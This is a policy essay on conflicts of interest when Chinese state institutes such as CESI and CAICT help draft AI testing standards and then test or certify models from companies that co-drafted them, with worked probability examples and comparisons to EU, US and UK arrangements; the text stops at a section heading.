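# When the body that tests or certifies AI systems also helps to write the standards

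## Who writes AI standards, who tests against them, and what counts as a conflict of interest

AI standards are published technical documents that set requirements for AI systems, or methods for testing whether a system meets them. Committees write them, and engineers from the companies that build AI usually sit on those committees, since few other people know the technology as well. Other bodies then test AI systems, often against these standards. In some places, one body helps to write a standard and later judges products whose makers also helped to write it. A buyer or regulator who relies on the verdict has good reason to ask how the body's double role affects it.

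Baidu's dealings with one Chinese state institute are an example of this arrangement. Baidu makes the chatbot Ernie Bot, which runs on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text. In July 2023, a national standards group announced the leaders of China's first task force for writing standards to test these models, Liao reported in *Baidu, Huawei, and Alibaba to Spearhead China's Effort to Draw Up LLM* (2023). Members had to show professional competence in both the theory and the industrial use of the models, which almost guaranteed seats for the companies that make them. Baidu became one of six joint team leaders, and its vice-president Wu Tian promised that it would take an active part in designing the national tests, according to Fan's *Baidu going full steam ahead to aid LLMs* (2023).

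In December 2023, Baidu's Ernie Bot and models from Qihoo 360, Tencent and Alibaba passed an official "Large Model Standard Compliance Assessment". The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, had launched the assessment, according to Global Times' *Four Chinese generative AI models pass official assessment* (2023). On 28 February 2025, China issued its national standard for testing large models, the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025). Its foreword lists 77 drafting organisations, with CESI first and all four companies whose models passed in 2023 also included.

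The four may not have been tested against a standard they helped to write, since the final text did not exist in 2023 and the newspaper did not identify the document that CESI used. By July 2025, though, the companies being tested and the drafters of the standard clearly overlapped. CESI's slides, *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), present its own benchmark, LMBench (a collection of test tasks with rules for scoring), and list the national standard among the documents that go with it. They also report evaluations of ten entities, which produced a "whitelist" of models. The five entities named in the slides, Alibaba, Inspur, Baidu, Zhipu and China Mobile, all helped to draft the standard, directly or through subsidiaries. CESI, which also worked on the standard, helps large state-owned companies to choose a model, and one of those companies, China Southern Power Grid, is a drafter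 too.

Anyone can see this because the foreword is public. Many standards bodies disclose less. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, partly because there is so little public data on who proposes a standard and who helps write it. Even the Chinese list falls well short of a drafting record, which would show who proposed, opposed and voted for each part. The list shows that Baidu was in the group but not what Baidu asked for.

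### Six steps from draft to appeal

Writing a standard and reaching a verdict that people can rely on takes six steps: drafting, adoption, testing, verdict, publication and appeal. These steps are easy to see separately in the Chinese standard.

Drafters decide what to measure and how. For this standard, they chose a long list of abilities, from classifying text to generating video, and had human graders score answers from one to five for qualities such as relevance, truthfulness and harmfulness. A recognised body adopts a standard by approving the text, which gives it official standing. The national committee on information technology put this standard forward. In July 2025 the committee's secretary general was also a vice-president of CESI, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), an account by the European standards bodies' expert in China.

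Testing means running the system and collecting results. The standard requires at least 200 test items for each ability and an average over three runs, but the tester assembles the questions from public collections and its own. The tester may also use another large model as the judge. Somebody then turns the scores into a verdict. A model must pass the basic tests before it attempts the advanced ones, but the Standardization Administration of China set no pass mark in this part of the standard, so whoever runs the test has to supply one.

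Publication determines who learns the result, and in how much detail. On its slide about LMBench, CESI gave the number of entities it had evaluated and named half of them, without scores. An appeal lets a company, or anyone else with a stake, contest the result. The slide doesn't mention appeals, but a single slide is weak evidence that no procedure exists.

One body may control a single step or most of them. CESI drafted, tested and gave the verdict, and its vice-president held a senior post in the committee that handled adoption. Influence over drafting can affect the verdict in several ways, some of them innocent.

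### Standards, evaluations, certificates and accreditation

The words for these activities have fairly settled meanings, and much confusion about AI testing comes from swapping one for another.

Under the definition used by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, a standard must be "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" (quoted in Roberts and Ziosi). That consensus is among the people who take part in the process. Standards are typically voluntary, but a law can make them binding (Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, *Discerning signal from noise*, 2023).

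In an evaluation, a tester examines a system and reports what it found, without formally passing the system. In certification, a body other than the maker formally states that the system meets stated requirements. A laboratory of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a second research institute under the same ministry as CESI, gave a "Multi-modal LLM Capability Certificate" to a model from the car website Autohome, as CAICT's *CTTL issue the first certificate of LLM capability evaluation* reports. CESI's whitelist falls between evaluation and certification, but a purchasing manager at a state company will probably read it as a certificate, whatever its formal status.

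Accreditation is official recognition that a testing or certifying body is competent and impartial. The accreditor examines that body, not the AI system.

In *Conformity Assessment Approaches*, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) also sorts assessments by who carries them out. The first party is the manufacturer or supplier, the second party is the buyer, and a third party is an outsider such as an independent laboratory. Any of them may run tests, but only a third party can certify. A company that publishes safety tests of its own model is doing first-party assessment, however rigorous the tests, and a bank that tries out a model before signing a contract is doing second-party assessment.

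The usual definition of "third party" leaves out a testing laboratory's relation to the standard it applies. ANSI treats a laboratory as independent if it has no interest in the supplier and no interest in the product as a user. A laboratory could meet that definition and still have written the entire standard it tests against.

### A conflict of interest is a condition

A conflict of interest exists when a body that owes people an honest judgment also has a stake, duty or relationship that could bias that judgment. It exists whether or not the judgment was actually biased, which is usually much harder to establish.

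Baidu's pass in December 2023 illustrates the difference. That summer the market research firm IDC had compared models from 14 Chinese developers, and Fan reported that Baidu's ranked first, with full marks on seven of twelve indicators. IDC sells research to technology companies, so its comparison is an imperfect check. Still, an examiner with no ties to Baidu might well have passed Ernie Bot too. CESI had a conflict of interest regardless, because if the model had been weak, it would have had to fail a company that was helping to lead the national work on test standards, and outsiders could not have known whether it was prepared to.

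Accountants have worked this idea out in some detail, because companies pay the auditors who check their books. Their international ethics code comes from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), and more than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to it. Under the code, accountants identify "threats" to principles such as integrity and objectivity, evaluate each one and deal with it. *Exploring the IESBA Code* (2022), a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, describes the test as whether a reasonable and informed third party would consider the threat to be at an acceptable level. An auditor's sincere belief that they are unbiased is not enough to pass. A threat that fails the test is a reason to change the arrangement, but it doesn't mean that anyone has done something wrong.

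Most AI evaluators are not accountants, so the code does not bind them, but its categories are already used outside the profession. In January 2025, IESBA (2025) described a new part of the code that covers everyone who checks companies' sustainability reports, whether or not they are accountants. Applying the categories to AI evaluators is a similar extension, with the complication that these evaluators often write the rules they apply.

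### Five threats to independence

The code has five kinds of threat: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation.

Self-interest is the simplest kind of conflict, in which a financial or other interest sways an evaluator's judgment. For example, an evaluator may depend on fees from the developer it evaluates and hope for another contract next year. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that leave them less dependent on their clients.

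A self-review threat arises when a body has to rely on its own earlier work and may not examine it properly. The obvious AI example is CESI using a standard that it helped to draft. If the standard omits an important kind of failure, a CESI tester who points this out is criticising their own institute. The accounting concept does not fit this case exactly, because it concerns an earlier judgment or service by the same person or firm, such as an auditor checking figures that a colleague prepared, whereas 77 organisations shared the drafting here. Shared drafting may weaken each organisation's attachment to any one clause, but it also means that most of the people qualified to find fault with the text work for an organisation named on it.

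Advocacy means promoting somebody's position so far that objectivity suffers. SESEC reported that CESI and the national AI standards subcommittee, whose secretariat CESI houses, will focus on using standards to speed up the adoption of AI in industry. That is a legitimate aim for a standards body, but it is awkward for an examiner because every model that fails slows adoption a little. CESI also promotes LMBench as a critical reference for companies choosing a model, which gives it a reason to defend LMBench.

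Familiarity is the threat that a long or close relationship makes a judge too sympathetic. TechNode's *Qihoo 360's new AI product becomes first in China to pass industry* (2023) reported that CAICT's working group on large language models had vice-chairs from iFlytek, Huawei and Baidu in June 2023, when a Qihoo 360 model became the first Chinese one to pass CAICT's evaluation. Qihoo 360 was not among the vice-chairs' companies that TechNode listed, so this is not evidence of favouritism. The threat arises in later evaluations, when CAICT's staff have to judge the work of people they meet regularly in committee.

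Intimidation is pressure, real or feared, that deters an assessor from being objective. Evaluators of the most advanced models often cannot do their work without non-public information, which developers grant through private contracts. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such assessments. This creates access dependence, in which the evaluator relies on the company's goodwill to see the system at all. Even without a threat, an evaluator who suspects that a harsh report would end the access may soften it, and readers would find that very hard to detect.

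### Independence from companies and independence from government

All five examples concern an evaluator's ties to companies or to an industry. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be "free from commercial or political influence". An auditor can be free from one kind of influence but not the other.

The Chinese testing standard contains a clear example of a political conflict of interest. Its harmfulness score covers prejudice, violence and discrimination, as well as content at odds with China's "core socialist values". A tester with no ties to Baidu or Alibaba could apply that criterion identically to every company and still enforce the government's political preferences. Careful testing cannot restore the independence that was lost when the standard was drafted.

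Ministries can also steer what the drafters work on. In 2024, China's industry ministry (MIIT) and other ministries issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, which set out a programme for AI standards. According to CESI's summary, the targets include creating more than 50 new national and sector standards by 2026 and promoting them in over 1,000 enterprises.

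A state body can also lose its independence from companies, even if it takes no fees from them. The subcommittee whose secretariat CESI runs has 602 enterprise members, by SESEC's count. One loss of independence can also lead to the other. A ministry that wants its national companies to thrive may press its own testing institute to treat them leniently, with the same effect a fee might have had. This can happen in any country, not only China, where the government both promotes an industry and funds its examiners. A private certifier is more distant from ministers but depends directly on paying clients.

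Which of these risks is greatest depends on who carries out each step, and the four systems compared below divide the steps differently. In the European Union, the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write standards, and products that meet them will be presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act, as Roberts and Ziosi note. Notified bodies, which member states authorise to assess products before sale, are mostly private certifiers. In the United States, the standards agency NIST houses the government's AI testing centre. In the United Kingdom, the AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) is the national standards body.

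| | Who drafts | Who tests | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | National committees of state institutes, companies and universities | State institutes, including CESI and CAICT | Yes |
| European Union | CEN and CENELEC committees, at the European Commission's request | The maker, or a notified body for some high-risk systems | Yes, where a notified body does the assessment |
| United States | NIST with a consortium that includes companies, and private standards bodies | The government's AI testing centre at NIST | No |
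| United Kingdom | BSI committees | AISI | None from AISI; BSI's group sells certification |

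## How helping to write a standard can tilt the later verdict

A tester who wants to pass a weak model has to do something improper during the test, such as raising a grade or dropping the hard questions, and a second tester who repeats the work may notice. Under a lenient standard, the model can pass without any such misconduct. For example, a company on the drafting committee argues for a clause that suits it, and the evaluator on the same committee accepts it, for good or bad reasons. A year later, the evaluator can apply the published standard honestly and still pass the weak model.

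The influence begins when the committee decides what to test, how to test it and what score is enough. It can continue after publication, when the evaluator has to interpret the standard and judge companies it knows from the committee.

### Scope, pass mark and test method

The most thorough way to tilt a verdict is to leave a risk out of the standard, because a tester who follows the text never looks for it. Suppose a company knows that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in long conversations, and the committee agrees to require tests of only single questions and answers. The chatbot passes, and the test records are accurate but contain nothing about long conversations. The only evidence of the omission is in the committee's papers, and only if someone proposed the missing test and was overruled.

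Committee members negotiate a standard's scope, definitions and content, as Hennessy and Mügge explain in *European standardization in flux* (2026), and what companies will want from that negotiation is fairly predictable. For *Safety first?* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, spoke to dozens of people who work on AI evaluation. It concluded that commercial incentives lead large developers to favour tests of performance, and of safety problems that could embarrass them, over tests of problems that may matter more to society.

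An outsider can look for gaps in a standard by comparing it with a list of known risks. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) compiled such a list as a checklist for drafters and warned that it is not exhaustive. But a gap is weak evidence of motive. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), existing standards don't yet deal adequately with AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision, and the ordinary slowness of committees would be enough to explain that gap.

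The pass mark turns a score into a verdict. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that in mature branches of safety engineering, engineers can look up a threshold in a standard, and meeting it counts as an acceptable outcome. They add that deciding what is acceptable is partly a moral judgment, which a company's own safety team should not make alone. A committee full of companies has a milder form of the same weakness, because its members usually know roughly how their models score and can tell which pass marks those models would easily meet.

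A drafter may also want a strict pass mark. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. A former congressional staffer told them that large companies may want rules that copy their existing practice. With such rules, they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. Whether drafters push for a stricter or a looser mark, the published standard contains only the final number. Earlier numbers and the names of the people who proposed them would appear only in the drafting record, if they were recorded at all.

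The test method determines how a risk is turned into a score, including which questions are asked, how many attempts are made, who grades the answers, and what instructions the graders follow. A measure can be easy to run and still miss most of the problem. One AI ethics researcher complained to Wei and colleagues that companies treat demographic diversity in generated text and images as the "holy grail" of AI ethics, when it covers very little of the harm. The method also determines which version of a system is tested. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and override its safety features. If a standard lets a company submit something other than its current product, the verdict may be correct for the version tested but wrong for the product. Once the standard is published, researchers with access to the model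 can try another method and compare the results, but the alternatives the committee rejected usually stay private.

### A worked example

Take a model whose true pass rate is 89%, meaning that it would answer acceptably 89% of the time over an unlimited supply of similar questions. A standard requires 1,000 questions and a pass mark of 90%, so the model needs at least 900 acceptable answers. It isn't good enough, but it may be lucky. If each question is an independent draw with the same chance of success, the number of acceptable answers, X, follows a binomial distribution:

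$$P(X \ge 900) = \sum_{k=900}^{1000} \binom{1000}{k} (0.89)^k (0.11)^{1000-k} \approx 0.169$$

Each term is the chance of exactly k acceptable answers. It is the chance of any one arrangement of k acceptable and 1,000 − k unacceptable answers, multiplied by the number of possible arrangements. The model will average 890 acceptable answers, with a standard deviation of √(1000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 9.9. A score of 900 is therefore about one standard deviation above its average, and the model will score at least that high by chance about one time in six.

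If the committee had agreed on a mark of 88%, the sum would start at 880 and the same model would pass about 86% of the time. If the committee had kept the 90% mark but worded the grading instructions so loosely that graders accepted one in ten of the answers that should fail, the share of answers graded as acceptable would be 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.901, and the chance of passing would be about 57%.

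| What the drafters agreed | Answers graded acceptable, on average | Answers needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% mark, strict grading | 89.0% | 900 | 17% |
| 88% mark, strict grading | 89.0% | 880 | 86% |
| 90% mark, loose grading | 90.1% | 900 | 57% |
| 88% mark, loose grading | 90.1% | 880 | 99% |

Real test questions often come in related groups, which makes scores vary more than the formula assumes and moves all four chances somewhat towards 50%. The drafting changes make almost no difference to models far from the line. A model with a true rate of 95% passes practically every time under all four versions, and one at 80% practically never does. Companies whose models sit just below a proposed mark have the most to gain, and they probably know it.

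Neither change leaves a trace in the test records, which would contain the questions, answers, grades, total and pass mark. Under the 88% version, a total of 885 is correctly recorded as a pass, and a second laboratory that repeated the test would usually pass the model too. Under loose grading, a checker who regraded every answer by the same instructions would reach much the same total. But if a dishonest tester had changed the grades, they would no longer match the answers and the instructions.

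To find the drafting change, someone would need the earlier draft with the 90% mark or minutes showing who asked for the looser wording, and these may be unavailable. A complainant whose case led the European Ombudsman to open an inquiry objected that the minutes of the committee writing the EU's AI standards were not public.

### After the standard is published

When a clause in a standard is vague, the evaluator has to settle part of its meaning during the test. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who have audited hiring software, argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) that a criterion must let an auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. A clause requiring "appropriate measures" against harmful output doesn't meet that requirement. Committees still write such clauses, often because members who disagree can all accept them. When an evaluator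 that sat on the committee later has to decide what is appropriate, it may remember what the companies there took the phrase to mean, while a company that wasn't there has to guess. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) predicts a similar problem with legislation, where overly vague regulation will very likely lead to deference to standards that industry offers. The effect of a vague clause shows in the verdicts if two evaluators read it differently, or if one evaluator reads it differently for different companies.

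Drafters also learn about the test early. The main danger is that a company trains its model on the questions themselves, which raises the score without improving the model much. The UK's AI Security Institute keeps some details of its methods confidential to prevent gaming, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. Suppose the company in the worked example learns 50 of the 1,000 questions in advance and trains its model to answer them perfectly. Its chance of passing under the original standard rises from 17% to about 34%.

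A drafter who never sees a test question still has months to practise the kinds of task that the standard will include. That can be harmless to the public, because a model that has practised reading tables may be better at reading tables. Rivals are worse off, since they start later and may fail or reach the market late with an equally good model. Fresh questions of the same kind can show whether a model has learned the task or only memorised answers, because memorised answers won't help it as much on new questions.

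An evaluator may also be reluctant to fail systems under a standard that it helped to write. Lam and colleagues raise a related worry, that auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the critical distance to judge how rigorous their testing is. A company that fails will probably attack the standard, and the evaluator must then defend its own drafting or admit a mistake, whereas a pass rarely leads to a dispute. Pride of authorship could instead make the evaluator stricter, so evidence is needed to show which way the bias runs.

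This kind of leniency appears in borderline cases, such as when the evaluator waives a clause or allows an extra attempt. Giving the model in the worked example two more tries, each with new questions, raises its chance of passing at least once from 17% to about 43%. An outsider can see the extra tries only if the evaluator records failed attempts as well as the final pass.

An evaluator that depends on AI companies for access and money can be biased even if it has never helped to write a standard. Writing standards with those companies gives it more to lose, because a company it offends can withdraw its engineers from the committee as well as its model from testing. The Ada Lovelace Institute found in 2024 that even an evaluator with access may only be able to send prompts to the model, without seeing the training data. Contracts and invoices would show that an evaluator depends on a company,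 but seldom how this affected its report.

### The case for drafting together

Companies know things about their systems that outsiders don't, such as which filters screen an answer before the user sees it and how often the model changes. A committee without that knowledge may write a test that nobody can run, or one that measures a system no customer uses. Wei and colleagues, who worry about industry influence, still call some participation inevitable and desirable, especially when it gives regulators technical expertise. Lawmakers hand the drafting to standards bodies for similar reasons. Hennessy and Mügge cite legislators' lack of expertise and the fact that standards are easier to update than laws. They also mention a less flattering motive, that standards bodies can settle sensitive issues away from public questioning.

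There is a precedent in medicine, where drug companies often help regulators choose the endpoints of clinical trials, the measures that determine whether a treatment worked. The Ada Lovelace Institute considers this input a key way to keep standards workable and up to date, and it stresses that the regulator still makes the final decision on whether the drug goes on sale.

Evaluators gain as well. A tester who tries out a draft may find that two careful graders disagree on a third of the answers, a problem that is much easier to fix before publication. Taking part also teaches testers what each clause is for, which helps them judge cases the text doesn't cover. If they stayed away, the companies would still write standards, but with one fewer critic involved.

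The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) makes the business case for shared standards. Standards committees have established procedures for bringing many interested parties to a consensus, which is meant to build trust, and a shared standard spares companies from meeting different technical rules in each country. Small firms also get a ready-made way to reassure customers. The Chamber represents companies that want market-driven standards, but it admits that some participants use drafting to promote their own policy or trade interests.

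The political scientist Nolan McCarty modelled regulators who depend on the firms they oversee for specialised information. As Moss and Carpenter summarise his model in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, decisions in complex fields may then seem to favour industry even when regulators are pursuing the public interest, and the result may in some cases still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book containing McCarty's chapter, objects that the model assumes firms fully understand the social costs of what they do. The objection applies to AI, because developers may be surprised by their own products.

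How much information companies share is also uncertain. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, and universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The count covers references to outside sources, so it would miss the unpublished operating experience that companies claim to contribute. Still, the finding is a reason to ask to see that experience rather than assume it.

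The case for joint drafting is strongest on test methods, where companies can explain what will and won't work and testers can check what they are told. On scope, companies know about failures that outsiders have never seen, but they have reasons not to volunteer them. Their advice on the pass mark can establish what today's models achieve, but not what the public should accept. Joint drafting can also clear up vague wording if the members write down what they understand it to mean, but if they keep that to themselves, they have an advantage over everyone else.

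The case for joint drafting leaves three problems unresolved. Joint drafting gives companies early knowledge of the test, and it may well increase an evaluator's reluctance to fail systems and its dependence on companies. The case is a good argument for companies and testers to talk during drafting, but a weaker one for letting the same testers give the verdict. Its defenders can reply that few people are competent to write standards or to test systems against them, so separate bodies would end up recruiting from the same small group.

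### What would count as evidence of bias

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as the process or result by which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry's interests, through the industry's own intent and action. They say anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, demonstrate that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

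Suppose again that a committee lowers a pass mark from 90% to 88% at a company's request. In one version, the company shows that human experts score only 88% on the same questions because the remaining answers are a matter of taste, and a university on the committee repeats the exercise and confirms the result. In another, the company knows that its own model scores 89% and gives a reason that nobody else can check. The published standard is the same in both versions, and the same company benefits. Only the second looks like capture, and even that would not meet the "consistently or repeatedly" part of the definition if it happened only once.

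So the company's benefit proves very little by itself. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found no evidence in the historical record of improper pressure from broadcasters, though other scholars had treated the decision as a classic case of established stations shutting out competitors. Listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision. Even proven misconduct may not explain a policy. Wallach writes that some officials at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, took bribes and excessive gifts, yet the agency's preference for more energy production had broad public support.

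Critics of AI standards often have trouble defining the public interest. Engstrom (2013) points out that any claim of capture needs such a definition and depends on a difficult judgment about what would otherwise have happened. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the intent of statutes. That works best where a standard supports a law, but many AI standards are voluntary. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues named 14 goals for AI regulation and agreed widely only on preventing harm. A critic can still ask whether each change served a purpose that the committee itself has declared.

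The three tests are demanding. Wallach notes that the scholars who devised them admit that even the strongest American example, the regulator that once controlled entry to the airline market, leaves room for doubt. Looser tests risk finding capture where there is none. Susan Webb Yackee, a political scientist, inferred capture when industry had sustained, disproportionate involvement and consistently influenced the outcome. Wallach objects that this cannot distinguish capture from firms winning the argument fairly. In a standards committee, firms often will win fairly, since they know the most.

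Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring proof of intent may lead them to miss some real cases of capture. They are most likely to miss what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators come to share an industry's view of the world and sincerely believe that helping it serves the public. This could plausibly happen to an evaluator who has spent three years in meetings with developers. There would be no incriminating letter to find, and the evaluator could honestly deny any intent to favor the developers.

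Research on AI has so far described how capture might work more often than it has shown that capture has happened. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues sorted 27 mechanisms into a taxonomy and identified 249 instances in 100 news articles in 2026, but they say they did not try to measure how far capture occurs. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. Both studies concern policy in general, and neither examined a test standard clause by clause.

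The best evidence of whether a standard was biased would be a drafting record with dates, names, reasons and the data behind each reason. Support from a member with nothing to gain, such as a consumer group, would suggest that a company's proposal was sound. A series of changes that all favoured the same companies, for reasons that others could not check, would suggest bias.

If an independent laboratory applies the same standard and fails models that the evaluator passed, the evaluator probably interpreted the standard leniently, allowed extra attempts or was reluctant to fail models. If the laboratory agrees with the evaluator but the models do badly on a test the companies had no part in writing, the difference probably comes from how the standard was drafted, although the new test could be faulty.

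One could also compare the pass rates of companies that helped draft the standard with those of other companies whose models are equally good on an independent measure, but this takes many verdicts. Even if drafters' borderline models passed 57% of the time and other companies' only 17%, a researcher would need about 22 borderline models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. CESI, for instance, had reported evaluating only ten entities by July 2025. With so few verdicts to compare, anyone looking for bias will depend heavily on the drafting record.

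## China: state institutes that draft, test and issue certificates

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the parent of both CESI and CAICT, is responsible for growing the country's AI industry. CESI works mostly on national standards, and CAICT works mostly through an industry alliance whose secretariat it runs. Both test products from companies they write standards with, and both issue certificates that those companies can show to customers. The internet regulator, rather than either institute, decides whether a chatbot may open to the public, under a separate and compulsory procedure.

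### What each institute tests, and what a company gets

CESI's influence over drafting comes largely from running the secretariat of the national AI standards subcommittee. In July 2025 the subcommittee had 27 working groups, according to SESEC. The group on models and algorithms, which had produced the national standard for testing large models, also planned to improve the test data and testing platform used to apply it.

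Companies often draft the standards. According to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), Huawei and Alibaba Cloud were among the companies leading a standard for rating how far a firm has adopted AI, and Alibaba Cloud staff were the main drafters of a proposed national standard on the risks of generative AI. Many experts at the meeting wanted to publish the risk standard quickly, even before the international standard it borrows from, to gain a first-mover advantage.

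Companies get a place on CESI's whitelist through LMBench. CESI has benchmarks for general models, for industries such as power, steel and finance, and for security. It combines automatic tests with human graders and expert review. It also helps state-owned companies, including the oil company Sinopec and the electricity company State Grid, to choose a model, and is writing a national guide to selecting models. One CESI diagram shows the whole route to market: study the technology, write the standard, evaluate products and form a directory, match suppliers with buyers, then deploy at scale.

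Buyers do take part in the drafting, which counts in CESI's favour. Sinopec and the offshore oil company CNOOC worked with CESI on a framework for evaluating petroleum models, and a company that will use a model has little reason to want a lenient test.

CAICT has evaluated AI products as a third party since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of Chinese bodies that resemble the American and British AI safety institutes. Qihoo 360's model passed its evaluation in June 2023, which had ten criteria, including multi-turn dialogue, coding and making images from text, TechNode reported. Later programmes cover narrower products. CAICT's laboratory CTTL certified the car website Autohome under an evaluation system for car-service platforms. More recently, CAICT opened an assessment of AI customer-service platforms and tied it to the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025.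 *Chinese AISI Counterparts* gives commercial incentives as a likely reason companies take part, since a good score helps to persuade customers.

CAICT does much of its drafting inside the AI Industry Alliance, founded in 2017 under the guidance of four government bodies, including the industry ministry and the internet regulator. By November 2024 the alliance had 1,102 members and 36 working groups and committees, according to SESEC's *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024). It publishes its own standards, including some for benchmark tests of large models, and runs such tests using a bank of 5.5 million items. It also advises on how generative AI services can comply with the rules. A member can therefore help write a specification, take the test and ask for compliance advice within the same organisation.

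CAICT is not among the drafters of the national testing standard, so its double role comes from its work on alliance and international standards. In April 2024 the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, approved six projects led by CAICT, including one on benchmark criteria for foundation models.

Little public information is available about who pays for these programmes. Companies register for CAICT's assessments, and the party that requests a test or certificate usually pays for it, so developers probably pay a fee. Sinopec or State Grid may pay for CESI's selection work, and the ministry may pay for some of the rest. The source of funding matters because an institute funded by buyers has less reason to please developers.

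### The 2023 assessment and the standard that followed it

The task force that Baidu helped to lead began work on the national testing standard on 7 July 2023. *Large scale model testing standard set for China* (Wang, 2023) reported that the Shanghai artificial intelligence innovation centre headed the task force. Baidu's five co-leaders were Alibaba Cloud, iFlytek, 360 (also known as Qihoo 360), Huawei Cloud and China Mobile.

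The first results, from CESI's December 2023 assessment, came about five and a half months later. Global Times mentioned no other testing body. The tests covered language, speech and images, and assessed how general, intelligent and secure each model was. Four companies passed: 360, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. All but Tencent had been joint leaders of the drafting team, Alibaba through its cloud subsidiary.

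Three out of four looks like a lot, but how suspicious it is depends on how many companies entered, and the newspaper gave no number. Suppose that N equally good companies entered, all six joint leaders among them, and that chance alone picked the four that passed. The probability that at least three of the four would be joint leaders is:

$$P = \frac{\binom{6}{3}\binom{N-6}{1} + \binom{6}{4}}{\binom{N}{4}}$$

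The top line counts the groups of four with exactly three joint leaders plus those with four, and the bottom line counts all possible groups of four. With ten entrants, P is about 45%, so the result would be unremarkable. With 30 entrants, it falls below 2%.

Even then, favouritism would be only one explanation. The joint leaders included some of China's largest AI companies, which had more money and engineers than most entrants, so they should have done better than chance. Tencent's pass is some evidence that a company could succeed without leading the drafting. The other three joint leaders, iFlytek, Huawei Cloud and China Mobile, were not in the first group. They may have failed, not entered, or not finished in time.

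CESI could have tested against an early draft of the national standard or an industry association's text. If it used the draft, the joint leaders would have had months of notice about the tests.

The standard was adopted on 28 February 2025, 14 months after the verdict, and took effect the same day. The Standardization Administration of China lists all six joint leaders of 2023 among the drafters, with CESI first and the Shanghai centre second. The self-review threat took an unusual form here because CESI had already passed four companies' models when it finished the standard. A final text that those models would have failed would have embarrassed both CESI and the companies. There is no public evidence that this affected the wording.

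The final text includes safeguards against careless testing. Human graders need written criteria and training, and the tester must check whether their scores agree. A tester who uses another large model as the judge must also use human reviewers. But the standard is meant for developers, service providers and customers, and it does not require an outside tester, so a company can apply it to its own model.

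Global Times named the companies that had passed, but it did not report the scores, the pass mark, the names of any companies that failed or any procedure for appeals. Pan Helin, a professor at Zhejiang University, was already treating the pass as a ranking. He told the newspaper that China's leading models would probably come from the four companies, while others might concentrate on particular industries.

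The pass wasn't a licence, however. Baidu said its chatbot already had more than 70 million users by November 2023, the month before the assessment.

### CAICT's safety assessments

CAICT launched a benchmark for AI safety in April 2024. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models that write computer code: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) in ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding.

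CAICT put 11 of 15 models in the two worst grades, so it was probably not just trying to flatter the industry. The results are still of limited use to customers, because CAICT kept most of them anonymous. A bank that wants to avoid the two high-risk models knows which three companies took part, but not which models to avoid. Anonymity also prevents outsiders from checking whether companies that helped to write CAICT's test methods got better grades. That check would be useful because the alliance was working on a specification for testing the security of code models by November 2024, although CAICT may have used a different method.

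In one of CAICT's tests, a conflict of interest gave a tester a reason to be harsh rather than lenient. CAICT and Ant Group, a financial technology company that also develops large models, jointly tested DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and found sensitive content in 6% of its reasoning processes. Ant was therefore helping to judge a competitor.

For 2026, CAICT invited Chinese companies to register, planned the tests for June and July, and promised certificates and public results. The programme's five categories are models, development platforms, applications, the use of AI for security, and infrastructure. One test is for AI smartphones, and another rates how autonomously AI writes code. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register, so readers will learn little from a list of certificates about the models that never entered.

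### Filing with the internet regulator

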